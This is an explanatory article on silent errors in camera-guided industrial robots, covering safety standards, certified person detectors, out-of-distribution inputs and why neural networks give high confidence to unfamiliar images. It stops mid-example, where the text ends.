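# Silent errors in vision-based industrial robots: confident wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs near people

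## How a camera-guided robot cell works and how it protects people

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that welds, paints, assembles or moves things in a factory. For decades most of these arms repeated fixed movements behind a fence, and every part had to arrive in the same place each time. Cameras allow the position of parts to vary more. A vision-guided robot photographs its surroundings, a computer works out from the picture where things are, and the arm moves accordingly. The program that interprets the picture is often a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers fit those numbers to example images because nobody can write down rules for what a person looks like in every light and from every angle.

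A neural network can give a high score to the wrong part or fail to detect a person. Such an error is silent when the robot's controller receives the output in the same form as a correct answer, with no warning that it is wrong. Silent errors matter most where people work within reach of the arm, especially when the inputs are unlike the images the network was trained on. How much harm they can do depends on how the cell uses the camera's output and on what other safeguards protect the worker from the arm.

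### From the camera to the arm

A cell is the area around one robot, including its equipment. In such a cell, an arm might pick metal brackets from a bin and hold them out to a worker, who screws them onto a housing. A camera above the bench takes a picture. The picture is a grid of numbers, for example 640 by 480 points with a red, green and blue value at each. Some cameras also record the distance to each point.

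The network turns the grid into a short list. Each entry has a box around some region of the image, a label such as "bracket", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program discards entries that score below a threshold, perhaps 0.5, which an engineer chose when setting up the cell. In a simple cell, it then passes on the label and coordinates as fact, without the score. Other software converts the position in the image into a position in metres from the robot's base. A motion planner computes a path for the gripper, and the controller drives the joint motors along it. None of these later steps checks the image again, so if the coordinates are wrong, the planner will produce a smooth path to the wrong place.

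Suppose the same camera also has to find people. Engineers train the network on photographs, called training data, in which someone has drawn a box around every person. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people in most such collections are walking or standing upright. The team, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, simulated a worker bending down to tie a shoe. If a worker did this beside the bracket robot and the network gave the bent figure a score of 0.35, below the threshold of 0.5, the entry would drop off the list. The controller would then receive the same input as if the floor were empty. This is a missed detection, or false negative. If the network instead gave a passing driverless cart a score of 0.6 for "person", that would be a false detection, and the arm would stop even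 though no one was there.

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would let the system detect the worker, but it would also stop the arm for more carts and for the occasional jacket on a chair. Adjusting the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. No threshold will detect a person if the network returned no box for them.

Research systems have more processing steps. The system in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) starts with two camera views. A neural network marks 13 body joints in each view, and the software combines them geometrically into a three-dimensional skeleton. A second network uses the last 50 skeletons, covering two seconds, to predict the next ten, covering 0.4 seconds. The software draws a sphere around each predicted joint, larger where the prediction is less certain. A checking program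 then tests whether any part of the arm could touch any part of the person during the robot's next planned movement or while it brakes to a stop afterwards. If not, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed, which ends in a stop. The test's geometry is rigorous, but it relies on joint positions from a neural network, so an unsafe movement can pass if the skeleton is badly placed.

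### Two jobs for one camera

Finding brackets is a process function because it does the productive work. Finding the worker so that the arm can stop is a safety function because its purpose is to prevent harm (the law has its own definitions). One camera could in principle do both jobs, and the networks might be nearly identical, but their errors have different consequences. If the network misses a bracket, the robot takes another picture. Picking the wrong bracket means scrapping a housing, though a bad grasp can also hurt someone nearby. If the network misses the worker and no other device detects them, the arm keeps moving.

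False detections are less serious than missed ones, but they still interrupt production. On traditional lines, entering the robot's area usually means a complete stop and restart, which can take up to ten minutes, according to InternetUA's *Нова система машинного зору відкриває шлях до спільних робочих зон* (2026). If a person detector stops the line for every passing cart, the plant has a reason to raise the detection threshold or switch the detector off. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, notes that the standard has a new clause requiring designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function.

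Safety functions also require more paperwork. Before designing the control system, the designer has to specify what triggers each safety function, how the system must react, how quickly it must do so and how reliable it must be. A system that only locates brackets or other parts doesn't need this specification, so a factory can choose a learned one based on its cycle time and retrain it when the parts change. A learned person detector that must stop the arm performs a safety function, so it has to meet the written requirements.

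### Fences, beams and force limits

The oldest protection is a fence whose gate cuts power to the robot when opened. Fences work, but the University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026) gives the standard complaints that they take up space, limit flexibility and slow production.

A light curtain replaces one side of the fence with a row of light beams, and the machine stops when something interrupts a beam. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a plane and measures the distance to the nearest reflecting object. This measurement makes speed and separation monitoring possible, in which the robot slows as a person approaches and stops before the person can reach it.

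*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studies two working factory cells that use a horizontal scanner and two nested fields to slow and stop the robot as a person approaches. The robot runs at full speed when the person's distance d is greater than d₁, the edge of the warning field, and stops when the person reaches the protective field at d₀. Between the two, the researchers model its speed as a fraction (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀) of normal speed. With d₀ at 1.5 metres and d₁ at 2.5, the robot runs at half speed when a worker is 2 metres away. The protective field has to be deep enough for the arm to stop before a person walking towards it can reach it. In one of the cells, it was 1.744 metres deep.

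Power and force limiting takes another route: the robot may touch people, but only gently. The Robot Report describes the limitation, which is that the stop comes only after the robot's hardware has registered a collision, so the method suits small, light and slow machines. People call such machines "cobots". The committee behind the robot standard rejects the word, according to a member from the chip maker Analog Devices writing in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*. On the committee's view it's the application that is collaborative, and any robot can take part in one with the right external equipment. (Two further methods complete the usual list: a monitored stop whenever someone is in the shared space, and guiding the arm by hand.)

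| Protection | What triggers it | Depends on a learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fence with interlocked gate | The gate opens | No |
| Light curtain | Something interrupts a beam | No |
| Laser scanner | Something reflects light inside a flat field | No |
| 3D distance camera or ultrasonic sensor with fixed zones | Something reflects light or sound inside a volume | No |
| Power and force limiting | Contact with the arm | No |
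| Learned person detector | A pattern in the image scores above the threshold for "person" | Yes |

Speed and separation monitoring has no row of its own because it can run on any of the distance measurements, a learned one included.

Thumm and colleagues observe that older zone systems treat every object in the zone as a human. This is crude, but its strength is that it uses no training data, so a worker who looks unusual is still detected. A worker in a fire-protection suit interrupts a light beam just as well as one in overalls, and so does a worker tying a shoe, if the beam is low enough.

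Direct measurement also has gaps. A flat scanner field misses an arm that reaches in above it. Sonair's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for an ultrasonic sensor covers persons, body parts and objects only if they are large enough for the device to detect. People also find ways around a zone, and DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) describes virtual reality tests of this behavior.

Sensors that treat everything as a person, such as light curtains, also stop the robot for carts and passers-by. In a survey of German system integrators cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75% reported that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. A learned detector is meant to stop the arm for workers and let carts pass. But to ignore carts, a system has to classify objects as people or non-people, which a light curtain never does, and it can therefore misclassify a person.

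### How safe is safe enough

Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function with ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. The grade, called a performance level (PL), runs from a (lowest) to e (highest). *EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, explains that designers determine the required level by how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. If an arm can crush a hand and someone works beside it all day, the required level is near the top of the scale.

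Each level corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents a safety function from operating when required, or makes it less likely to. The ranges in the table come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, and the last column, added here, converts them into hours.

| Level | PFH_D (per hour) | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
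|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

Designers of collaborative robot applications commonly aim for PL d, which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running, so a factory can't confirm the figure by waiting for failures. Designers calculate it from component failure rates and the share of faults that the system detects by itself.

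A system needs more than a PFH_D in the right range to reach a performance level. The standard also sets requirements for the control system's architecture, which it sorts into categories. In Category 3, for example, a single fault must not disable the safety function. Designers must also guard against common-cause failures, where one condition defeats several protections at once, and systematic faults, which are errors in the design itself. Thumm and colleagues calculate a PFH_D just inside the PL d range for their camera system under their test conditions. They call this result necessary but not sufficient, because a single-channel system like theirs can't meet Category 3 on its own.

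Neural networks fit worst with the parts of safety standards that cover systematic faults. Much of the PFH_D calculation deals with hardware that breaks, such as a relay that sticks or a processor that fails, but a network that misses a bent-over worker is running exactly as its engineers built it and may well miss the same pose again. The committee member in ELE Times says that, in general, systematic failures are a bigger concern than random hardware faults in complex technology. Yet DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. A very low failure rate for the camera, processor and relays therefore doesn't show how often the network overlooks people.

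Both main standards are recent. ISO (2023) published the fourth and current edition of ISO 13849-1 in April 2023. That edition renamed PFH_D to "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour" and shortened the abbreviation to PFH, with no technical change, but many engineers still use the old abbreviation. In the European Union, the 2015 edition remains valid alongside the new one until 15 May 2027, though a new Machinery Regulation replaces the existing directive earlier, on 20 January 2027.

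Both parts of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, were revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and replaces the 2011 edition, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Part 2, which ISO (2025) published in February, covers the application and the cell. The revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for collaborative robots, and it requires more than 20 safety functions where the 2011 text required only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also dropped a rule that had made redundancy the default. Designers can now instead meet a limit on the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH_D) of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, a little under the midpoint of the range for performance level d (PL d).

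### Certified cameras in 2026

Safety-rated cameras have been around for years, so camera-based systems need to be distinguished from learned ones. SafetyEYE, an older system from Pilz, signals when objects enter zones the user has defined in space. Industrie Online's *SafetyEYE security camera system* lists it as suitable for applications up to PL d. The sensor maker SICK sells a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light, with a safety range of 2 metres and a rating of PL c, according to Robotics & Automation News (2023). All about automation's *SafetySight Iridio safety camera* describes another camera that checks for movement in the danger area before a machine restarts, up to PL d.

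The SR-1, a new system from the Cincinnati company Sensory Robotics, uses 3D sensing to create live safety zones around fast, powerful robots without a fence, according to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System*. InternetUA gives the system's performance level as PL d.

Certified products that recognise people with a neural network are much rarer. The clearest case is NeuraSafe, a camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta. Brno Region describes it as a small box with a camera and a neural network that analyses a machine's surroundings in real time. When someone crosses a virtual fence, the machine slows or stops. Invanta announced the sensor's certification to SIL 1 in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) and called it the first of its kind in the world. SIL (safety integrity level) is a parallel scale from the standard IEC 61508.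 SIL 2 covers the same failure range as PL d, and SIL 1 allows ten times as many dangerous failures. NeuraSafe can therefore perform lower-risk safety functions, but by itself it doesn't reach the level a shared robot cell commonly needs. Invanta says it is working on higher levels.

Other learned detectors are less directly connected to the stop circuit. IEN Europe's *AI Camera for Collision Warning in Industrial Environments* describes a camera from the sensor maker ifm that detects people and warns of collisions involving vehicles such as construction machines. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Enhances cleanroom automation safety* (2026) describes a module that Omron sells to supplement machine interlocks. Its network was trained specially on workers in cleanroom suits because the suits distort the shape of the body. The need for a special version suggests that these detectors depend closely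 on their training images.

Kurzidem and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS built a research system that detects people in order to stop a robot arm, with a target of PL b. It missed 1,897 of 7,532 people on a test set that they filled with difficult cases. They write that technical and legislative challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. That seems right for PL d, the level that shared robot cells usually require, because no learned person detector with a public PL d certificate appears to be on the market in late 2026. It is too strong as a claim about all safety-critical environments, because NeuraSafe has its certificate.

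The two cells that Bajrami and colleagues worked in show what factories do in the meantime. A learned camera system tracked the operators over several shifts and mapped where they stood. The software used this map to propose a better protective field, about 17% shallower in one cell, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two. The laser scanner still protected the operators. The camera had no connection to the robot's controls, every field the software could propose already met the required stopping distance, and a safety engineer reviewed the proposal before anyone changed a setting. The companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell without these conditions, and even with them the researchers could not find a third company willing to try it.

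## What silent errors and out-of-distribution inputs are

A silent error gives the robot's controller no warning. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe it as a confident but wrong output, with no crash, exception or error code to alert the rest of the system. They contrast this with conventional safety software, whose failure modes engineers analyse with established methods. Whether a learned component is right depends on its data as much as on its code.

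### Wrong answers and missing answers

A silent error is either a confident wrong answer or a missed detection. In the first case, for example, the network labels a worker's forearm "bracket" with a score of 0.93, and the robot arm reaches for it. In the second, the network returns no entry for the forearm. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses "silent failure" mainly for missed detections, in which a detector confidently returns an empty result although someone is there.

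Yang and Wang tested a pedestrian detector in 100 simulated road scenes made difficult by rain, fog, glare and street furniture blocking the view. To pass, the detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. It failed in 31 scenes and gave no internal sign of trouble in any of them. In one, a low sun saturated the camera for about a second and a half, and a pedestrian disappeared from the output for 12 consecutive frames. In two others, the detector labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence.

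Engineers can log and study the score of a wrong label, but a missed person may have no score, so checking scores may not reveal the error. The worker tying a shoe, whose box scored 0.35, would still appear in a log of discarded boxes. If the network had never proposed a candidate box for the worker, there would be nothing to log.

Detectors often produce no candidate box for an object when its background changes. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) placed objects from everyday photographs on new natural backgrounds and ran five detectors on the results. Missed objects per image rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false detections fell by at least a third. On the backgrounds least often found with the object, the share of objects covered by at least one candidate box, whatever its score, fell by 22.5%. The average score of the remaining candidates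 fell by only 3.3%, but that average leaves out every object that lost its candidate, so it understates the detector's decline. Lowering the threshold recovered only part of the loss.

### What a silent error is not

An error with a low confidence score is usually harmless, because the system can refuse to act on it. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a vision system accepts confident predictions and abstains on the rest. For example, if the best bracket in the bin scores 0.3, the robot cell takes another picture. Most errors do have low scores. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) examines a model that works out three-dimensional structure from photographs. The model failed on 64% of image pairs in the quarter where its confidence was lowest, and on 6% in the quarter where it was highest. A system that abstains only when confidence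 is low would accept the errors in that highest quarter.

Here, "confident" means only that the prediction's score is above the threshold. The controller of a simple cell never receives the score, so it responds the same way to a wrong box scored 0.51 as to one scored 0.99.

Sensor faults are defects in the equipment. If someone unplugs the camera, no picture arrives and the software raises an error. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) separates hardware defects from insufficiencies of the function itself, such as a network that misses a gloved hand. A hardware defect can also cause a silent error. If the camera freezes and keeps sending a picture of an empty floor after a worker walks in, the network describes the picture correctly, but the controller gets a wrong output with no warning. Comparing successive frames would expose the frozen camera, since sensor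 noise makes live images differ slightly, but it would not detect the missed hand.

A deliberate attack can produce the same output as an accident. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines an adversarial attack as a change to an image that makes a network fail with high confidence, and distinguishes it from other changes by its malicious intent. An engineer can estimate how often a low sun will cause glare, but an attacker chooses when to act, so an error rate measured on ordinary images doesn't apply to attacks.

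### Unfamiliar to which model?

Silent errors become more likely on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training images. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that the term has no generally agreed, precise definition. The usual working rule, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives to students in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, is to judge an input against the model's training set. A picture of a hand in a blue glove is OOD for a model trained on bare hands, while a picture of a bare hand is OOD for a model trained on a line where everyone wears blue gloves.

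Test images can therefore stop being OOD as training data changes. For years, researchers tested image classifiers on photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, which the carefully selected training sets of the time did not contain. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched some 400 million web images and easily found pictures with the same kinds of damage. A good score on the old test may now show only that the model trained on similar images. The team had to invent six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, to make test images that were unfamiliar again.

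Inputs can be unfamiliar in several ways, and *Position* (2026) cites work that warns against treating them as a single phenomenon. The simplest case is a new kind of object. Guérin and colleagues give the example of a frog shown to a classifier that can output only "cat" or "dog", so any answer is wrong. A detector, unlike this classifier, can correctly return nothing for a stray spanner in the bracket bin, but it can also mislabel the spanner as a bracket.

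More often, the model should be able to handle the object, but the object's appearance has changed. Gloves change how a hand looks, a new supplier's paint changes how a part looks, and a failing lamp changes how everything in view looks. This is called covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the correct answer for each input, p(y | x), stays the same. Pose also changes an object's appearance. When Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated objects within their original photographs, the five detectors they tested missed 93.5% more of them on average, which suggests that detectors may also miss more workers who bend or lie down.

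Finally, a familiar object can appear in a new context. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot that was trained on images of pans in kitchens and fails to recognise a pan on a sofa. Strictly, this is covariate shift again, since only the input has changed, but it is easy to overlook because the pan itself is the same. Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary, unedited photographs. They sorted 36,335 objects by how typical each kind of object is of its scene. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. Surprisingly, they also missed 8% to 23% more in the most typical fifth than in the middle fifth.

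### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Guérin and colleagues sort inputs into four groups, according to whether an input resembles the training data and whether a given model gets it right. The two often go together, but a model also gets some familiar inputs wrong and some unfamiliar ones right.

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A bare hand in plain view, detected | A half-hidden bare hand, missed although training included many; a frozen image of an empty floor, reported as empty after a worker has walked in |
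| **Unfamiliar input** | A part in a new colour, picked correctly | A gloved hand, missed by a model trained on bare hands; a worker's reflection in polished steel, reported as a person behind the panel |

The gloved hand is the standard case, in which the input is unfamiliar and the output is wrong. The half-hidden hand is a harder problem, because part of the evidence is missing from the picture and training on more images of the same sort has not solved it. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a widely used detector on 2,693 held-out photographs from the collection it was trained on, and it found only 64.3% of the people in them. They cite earlier work that names small size and occlusion (something blocking the view) as the main causes of such failures. The 64.3% figure covers people at all distances in everyday scenes, so it doesn't measure how often a detector would miss a worker standing at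 a bench. It does show that a detector can miss many people even when nothing in the scene is unfamiliar.

The reflection is harder to classify as familiar or unfamiliar. It looks like a person, which is as familiar as anything in the training set, but its setting is unfamiliar if the training images had no polished steel. The label "person" is partly right, since a worker is nearby, but the position is wrong. If the software places the worker two metres further away than they are, the arm may keep moving. The frozen image is a familiar input because the picture itself is normal, although it is out of date.

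Correct outputs on unfamiliar inputs are also common. Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm by trial and error to pick up a box and carry it to a target, then changed the task and ran it 100 times under each change. The arm had no camera and relied on 25 numbers describing positions and movements, so the test concerns unfamiliar situations in general, not vision.

| Change since training | Delivered to target | Dropped from over 10 cm |
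|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere in place of the box | 56 | 36 |
| Box sliding at 0.25 m/s | 44 | 68 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |

All five changes were new to the arm, and its success rate ranged from 89% down to 14%. Knowing that a situation is unfamiliar therefore does little to predict how badly the arm will perform. With the heavy box, the arm failed 18 times but dropped the box 30 times, so in at least 12 runs it dropped the box and still delivered it. Those runs count as successes for production but as errors for safety, because the falling box could have hit someone's foot.

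Uncertainty scores don't always match how familiar an input is, either. Valdenegro-Toro describes a network trained on handwritten digits and then shown pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet some of the clothing received very low uncertainty, and some malformed digits received high uncertainty. Guérin and colleagues use such mismatches to argue that a monitor should detect errors rather than unfamiliar inputs.

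### Why nobody can draw the boundary

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that new images almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all blends of those images in any proportion. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of examples has to exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d before a new point is likely to land in the hull. For d = 100, the dimension of a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels, that is about 11 trillion examples. If every image outside the hull counted as out of distribution, practically every new image would qualify, including the ones that models get right, so an engineer could not use the hull to decide when a robot should stop.

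Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that raw pixels are the wrong basis for judging whether an image is inside the hull. In small image classifiers, the last layer before the decision held 128 numbers per image, and he could compress these to eight or even four with almost no loss of accuracy. In that compressed space, most new test images lay inside the hull. The same picture can therefore be inside or outside depending on which numbers describe it. He also found that closeness to training examples tracked accuracy better than being inside the hull did, which suggests that accuracy falls gradually with distance from those examples rather than suddenly at the hull's boundary.

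Probability alone doesn't determine where to draw the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Accepting a region that holds 95% of the training distribution and rejecting the rest is ambiguous because, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, infinitely many regions hold 95%. Choosing the densest region doesn't solve this, because density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose the average brightness x of images from a robot cell is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If we store y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y). An image with x = 0.1 now has nine times the density of one with x = 0.9, so a density rule would reject the brighter image first, even though neither image has changed.

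The training set also has gaps within the range it covers. Valdenegro-Toro calls them holes and gives the example of a cat and dog dataset that lacks certain breeds. A hand dataset might have thousands of images each of bare hands and thick work gloves but none of thin transparent gloves.

Some images are more unfamiliar than others. Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs in steps. At one intermediate step, a classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13% but was still above 80%, and they found no principled point at which to start calling the images out-of-distribution (OOD). Their less ambiguous alternative is to call a *set* of images OOD when a model's accuracy on it falls below a limit that the user picks. A factory could photograph 500 gloved hands, run the model and find that its accuracy is below the limit. The 500 images would then be OOD as a set, but this wouldn't determine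 whether the next image, of a hand in a torn glove, belongs with them.

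## Why networks give high scores to unfamiliar inputs

A network's confidence score drops on average when an input is unlike its training data, but it often stays well above the threshold at which a robot acts. A drop on every such input would help a great deal, because nobody can draw a firm line between familiar and unfamiliar images. The score stays high partly because of the formula that produces it.

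### Confidence is a comparison between classes

The simplest case is a classifier, a network that assigns a whole picture to one of several classes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the raw scores z₁ to z_K into confidences that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

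The largest of these becomes the confidence score. Suppose the classes are "bracket", "screw" and "hand".

| Raw scores (bracket, screw, hand) | exp of each | Confidence in "bracket" |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 54.6, 2.72, 1 | 0.94 |
| −4, −7, −8 | 0.0183, 0.0009, 0.0003 | 0.94 |
| 8, 2, 0 | 2,981, 7.39, 1 | 0.997 |

The confidence in the second row is still 0.94, even though every raw score is low, which looks like weak evidence for all three classes. The bracket leads the screw by 3 and the hand by 4, as in the first row, and softmax depends only on these leads. Subtracting 8 from every raw score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Doubling the raw scores doubles the leads, which raises the confidence to 0.997 although the order of the classes is the same.

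The confidences must also add up to 1, even for a stray spanner that belongs to none of the three classes. The network will have low confidence in every class only if the raw scores are close together, and nothing in the formula ensures this for an unfamiliar object.

### What happens far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for a large family of networks, those built from units called ReLUs, confidence goes to 1 as inputs move away from the data in almost any direction. A ReLU outputs max(0, t) for a number t, so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

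The proof starts by fixing which units are on (passing their number along) and which are off. Each layer then only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to f(x) = Vx + a, where x is the list of pixel values, V is a table of weights with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. A network with N units has at most 2^N on/off patterns, so the input space splits into a finite number of regions, each with one such formula. The regions have flat faces and are convex, so a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

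Multiplying all the pixel values of an image x by a growing number α moves the point αx along a ray from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one and stays in it.

In that last region the raw score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. Barring an exact tie, one class has the largest v_k · x, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α while the constants a_k stay fixed. With two classes, a lead of 0.3α and constants of zero, the confidence is 0.57 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 30. The third row of the softmax table shows the same effect with a smaller multiplier.

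The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical rows in a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it. Dividing all the raw scores by a fixed number doesn't avoid the result, because a larger α offsets the division. Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, do avoid it. In these networks, each training example contributes less to the raw scores as distance from it increases. For inputs far from all the examples, the raw scores therefore approach zero and the confidence approaches 1/K, the probability of picking the right class by guessing at random.

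The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as the team itself points out, because pixel values have a maximum. No camera can deliver a picture of a bracket with every value multiplied by 30. A gloved hand isn't "far away" in the theorem's sense either, since its pixel values fill the same range as those of a bare hand. Many newer networks also use smoother functions than the ReLU, which the theorem as stated doesn't cover. The theorem shows that high confidence on strange inputs is built into a common network design, but an engineer can't use it to predict what score a network will give the next odd picture in a factory.

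The team's experiments address that question more directly. They scaled up random noise until their classifiers reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. At least 98.7% of the clipped images still scored above 95% confidence. A robot's camera would be unlikely to take such images, but the researchers also tested classifiers on ordinary pictures unlike their training data.

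| Network trained on | Pictures shown | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small photos of ten kinds of animal and vehicle | New photos of the same ten kinds | 0.949 |
| | House numbers | 0.800 |
| | Classrooms | 0.738 |
| | Smoothed random noise | 0.825 |
| Handwritten digits | New digits | 0.991 |
| | Handwritten letters | 0.821 |
| | Clothing | 0.654 |

Confidence fell on unrelated pictures, but a network with no basis for choosing among ten classes should give each a score of 0.1. For the network trained on animals and vehicles, a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of familiar photos also accepted 78% of the house-number pictures.

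Hein and colleagues then trained the networks on noise images as well, teaching them to give every class the same confidence on noise. Accuracy on familiar photos stayed about the same. Confidence dropped to 0.1 on new noise images and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers. But it stayed at 0.764 on a second collection of small photos, which showed other kinds of object but looked similar to the familiar photos. This result is discouraging for factories, because a gloved hand or a repainted part resembles the training images much more than noise does.

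### What training rewards

Training adjusts the network's weights, which determine its raw scores, to reduce a quantity called the loss. For one training picture, the usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the confidence given to the correct class. A correct answer at 0.94 confidence gives a loss of 0.066. Doubling all the raw scores raises the confidence to 0.997 and cuts the loss to 0.0028, without changing which class ranks first. Once a network gets nearly all its training pictures right, training can still reduce the loss by widening the gap between the correct class's raw score and the others.

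*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that late in the training of one 110-layer network, its error on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on the same pictures got worse. The network was choosing the right class more often, but its confidence was becoming less accurate. Across the paper's experiments, networks were more overconfident when they were deeper, wider or trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The paper does not claim that these factors cause overconfidence. An engineer who picks the network with the fewest errors may therefore pick one with worse confidence scores.

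The loss is also computed only on the training images. If none of them shows a gloved hand, the network's confidence on a gloved hand, whether high or low, does not affect the loss. That confidence is a by-product of what the network learned from the training images.

#### When different inputs become the same numbers

Before the last layer, a network condenses each picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called features, and it computes the raw scores from those alone. Training pushes the features to separate the classes, but not to preserve anything else about the picture. A network that only has to distinguish brackets from screws could do so with features for "long, grey, bent in the middle". A worker's forearm in a grey sleeve also fits that description. If the forearm and a bracket have the same features, they get the same raw scores and the same confidence, and no later step can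 distinguish them.

When a network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, researchers call it feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows that it also defeats a method designed to avoid softmax's weakness. The method replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose confidence is high near its training examples and lower away from them. But the method measures nearness between features, so it returns high confidence for an unfamiliar input whose features match those of a familiar one. The usual training objective for such models encourages feature collapse.

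Testing a network on familiar pictures won't reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two tiny networks that separate two crescents of points. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but the ordinary network's features had partly collapsed, which made its uncertainty unreliable. The example shows that two networks can have the same test accuracy and still behave differently on inputs unlike those in the test set, though a toy problem can't show how common this is in a bracket detector.

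Collapse isn't inevitable. One remedy requires the distance between two feature lists h(x) and h(x′) to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

With L₁ above zero, two different inputs can't share the same features. In the experiments of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped in feature space unless the network had a constraint of this kind. The constraint has a drawback in principle, because a classifier is supposed to ignore differences that don't matter, such as a hand lying ten centimetres further to the left. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects feature collapse to the tendency of ordinary training to give all members of a class similar, sometimes identical, features.

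#### When the background does the work

A network can also keep the wrong information. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) traces feature collapse partly to spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but have nothing to do with what makes an object a bracket. Relying on these patterns can improve results on the training data, so training does not penalize it.

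Suppose every bracket in the training pictures lay in a blue bin and every other object lay on a grey bench. Training might then arrive at this lead for "bracket" over "other":

lead = 4 (if the background is blue) + 2 (if the shape is right) − 3

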